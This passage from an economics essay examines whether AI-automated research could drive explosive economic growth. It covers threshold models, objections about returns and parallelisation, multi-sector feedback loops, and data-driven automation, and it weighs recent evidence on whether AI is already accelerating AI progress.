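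| 0.95 | 1.27 | 63% | 31 |
| 1.00 | 1.32 | 75% | 28 |

The row for 0.95 is the case where natural resources keep their 5% share of income. In the last section, growth from saving alone eventually stopped in that economy. With research, growth accelerates, although it still takes three decades to go from very fast to explosive. A rising resource share would lower d, so an economy could start above the threshold and later drop below it.

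Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely (a probability of 10 to 33%) that scarce inputs would prevent explosive growth. They also argue that explosive growth does not require better technique. They calculated that, at 2023 prices, enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough for growth of 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the result fails at those prices. The $15,000 figure also leaves out the cost of robots. Overall, they judge that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

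### Two objections to the threshold

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls such forecasts a trivial consequence of models in which growth fades if returns are slightly below a threshold and output becomes infinite if they are slightly above it. The table weakens this objection, because it shows that an economy just above the threshold would take centuries to reach that point.

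A stronger point in the reply is that r need not stay at 0.32. Its author expects the return to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, and compares AI workers with migrant labourers in Qatar, who are so numerous that one more adds little. The comparison is weak, since Erdil and Besiroglu's economy adds equipment along with workers. A fall in r could still stop growth from accelerating, but it would have to be large. If d is 0.95, growth keeps accelerating as long as r is above 0.05. The objection therefore requires either returns to research close to zero or scarce resources that take a much larger share of income.

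The reply also argues that increasing returns in one firm or city need not produce increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits in better ways to make pizza becomes more and more productive, but its discoveries may be useless once people tire of pizza and want hamburgers. This would lower r if ideas were spread over more and more products, though the estimate of 0.32 already comes from an economy whose range of products was growing.

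The author expects a fast but temporary rise in growth, not an explosion. One reason is the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP has tended to grow by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, with rare breaks when a technology such as electricity spreads. Adding one point a year to a TFP level of 100 is 1% growth at first and 0.5% a century later. Both that pattern and the 0.32 figure come from a period when people did all the research, so they are weak evidence about what happens when machines do it.

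Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, challenges another assumption of standard models, that progress can become arbitrarily fast if research effort is large enough. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds no discovery if it repeats the first team's work. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, and some steps have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

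Trammell adds a limit, which better tools can raise, on how much research effort people can use at once. If that limit rises as fast as research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automating research raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured the limit. He proposes giving growing teams of AI agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents stop helping.

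### A network of research sectors

Erdil and Besiroglu treat research as one activity, but some discoveries also make research cheaper. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, in which progress in one helps research in others, with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI helps to design better software and chips, which provide more AI labour for the next round of research. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, which pays for more chips and more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

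A simplified version of the model shows how the loops add up. Let AI do a share f of the tasks in every sector, and suppose that tasks combine in Cobb–Douglas fashion, so that 1% more AI labour raises the work done in each sector by f%. Let r be 1 for AI software, 5 for chips and one third for all other research, and let workers receive two thirds of income. These are round numbers, chosen because returns to research have been much higher for chips than elsewhere. The last column shows how much extra AI labour each sector brings back after AI labour has risen by 1%:

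| Sector | Loop | If AI does all tasks | If AI does 13.3% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Technological | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| Chip research | Technological | 5.0% | 0.67% |
| Production | Economic | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| Other research | Economic | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Total | | 7.5% | 1.00% |

Once the total passes 1%, each round is larger than the last. In this version that happens when AI does about 13% of tasks, as in the full model, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Growth rises steeply just before the threshold, and automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the growth rate. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere makes output infinite within six years.

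The table also shows why the software loop by itself is close to the threshold for sustaining accelerating progress. With r at 1, fully automated software research returns exactly as much AI labour as it started with. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier Forethought essay that draws on the same mathematical work, put the chance that this loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips.

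The 13% depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption, which rules out weak links. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, making 13% of tasks free raises a sector's output by 15%, or by 32% once people have moved to the remaining tasks, and then the gain stops. Davidson and colleagues accept this but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is much more demanding than reaching 13% once, and it resembles the model of Jones and Tonetti, in which the last few tasks decide the outcome. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how good it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

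### Data as a by-product of production

Some improvements come from production itself, without a research budget. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a model in which doing any task produces data that can train AI to do it better. A nurse's notes help train a nursing robot, for example, so workers gradually train their replacements. Data never wears out, but it has diminishing returns. If machine productivity is proportional to data raised to the power 0.2, ten times as much data makes machines 58% more productive.

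Suppose machines already do all tasks, so that output is

Y = D^0.2 × K

where D is all the data that past production has left behind. There are three cases:

- If capital is fixed and only data accumulates, output eventually grows in proportion to the fourth root of time. After it has doubled once, doubling it again takes 16 times as long as the economy has already been running, so growth fades away.
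- If the productivity of machines is fixed and only capital accumulates, this is the AK model, and output grows at a constant rate.
- If both accumulate, faster production creates more data, which makes capital more productive and pays for more capital. Growth accelerates until output becomes infinite in finite time.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, d is 1 here and data replaces research, so any positive return to data is enough. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the result holds even when tasks are gross complements, because accumulating data eventually lets machines take over every task. But if capital is fixed, people keep a long tail of tasks that shrinks ever more slowly.

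The proof gives no date, and it leaves out land and energy. A resource share of 5% would lower d to 0.95, and data would then need an exponent above 0.05. The model also assumes that data on every task keeps improving machines forever. That is plausible for writing software, where people can record almost everything, but less plausible for comforting a frightened patient.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

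The strongest recent sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since 2022, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

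This does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The slow years also make the change look larger than it was. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* by thezvi points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. The test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

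Measures of finished models look steadier. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it rose by a steady 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This trend is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether each point is as difficult to gain as the last.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Weak links would produce this result, because writing code faster does little for research that still waits on human decisions and experiments. At the end of November, however, the newspaper The News International quoted Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.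 Both statements might be true if the effect is new, but an interview is weaker evidence than a report with figures.

The data do not yet show how much progress comes from a research feedback loop and how much from higher spending, since investment in chips has risen steeply over the same period. A better test would be whether each unit of research effort, including the computing used for experiments, yields more progress than before. If progress comes mostly from higher spending, it should slow when spending levels off.

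### Investment or innovation?

In her case against capital, McCloskey distinguishes accumulation, which runs into diminishing returns, from new ideas, which do not. AI that does research would make this distinction less clear, because a firm could get new ideas by buying chips. The distinction is already somewhat unclear, since national accounts count spending on research and software as investment.

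Growth accounting would not settle whether the growth came from investment or from better technique. With r at 0.32 and d at 0.95, better technique would account for about a quarter of growth on the accelerating path and more capital for the rest, so a statistician could fairly call it growth by investment. But under the correction used for Britain, which credits technique with the investment it induces, technique would account for more than all of the growth, because output would grow faster than capital. Neither capital nor research alone would make growth accelerate in this economy.

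In Solow's standard model, a higher saving rate raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. In an economy past the threshold, it would make growth accelerate sooner. Lewis's view that the growth of capital and of technique is a single phenomenon would fairly describe an economy with automated research.

McCloskey's claim that invention must come before investment would hold up better than her account of returns to capital. No amount of extra saving could have bought an AI researcher in 1700 or in 1990. Somebody had to invent one, and until then additional computers ran into diminishing returns. People would also still decide whether firms may use AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules to delay AI's effects more than prevent them, partly because Britain failed to keep its new machines to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating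 and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out.
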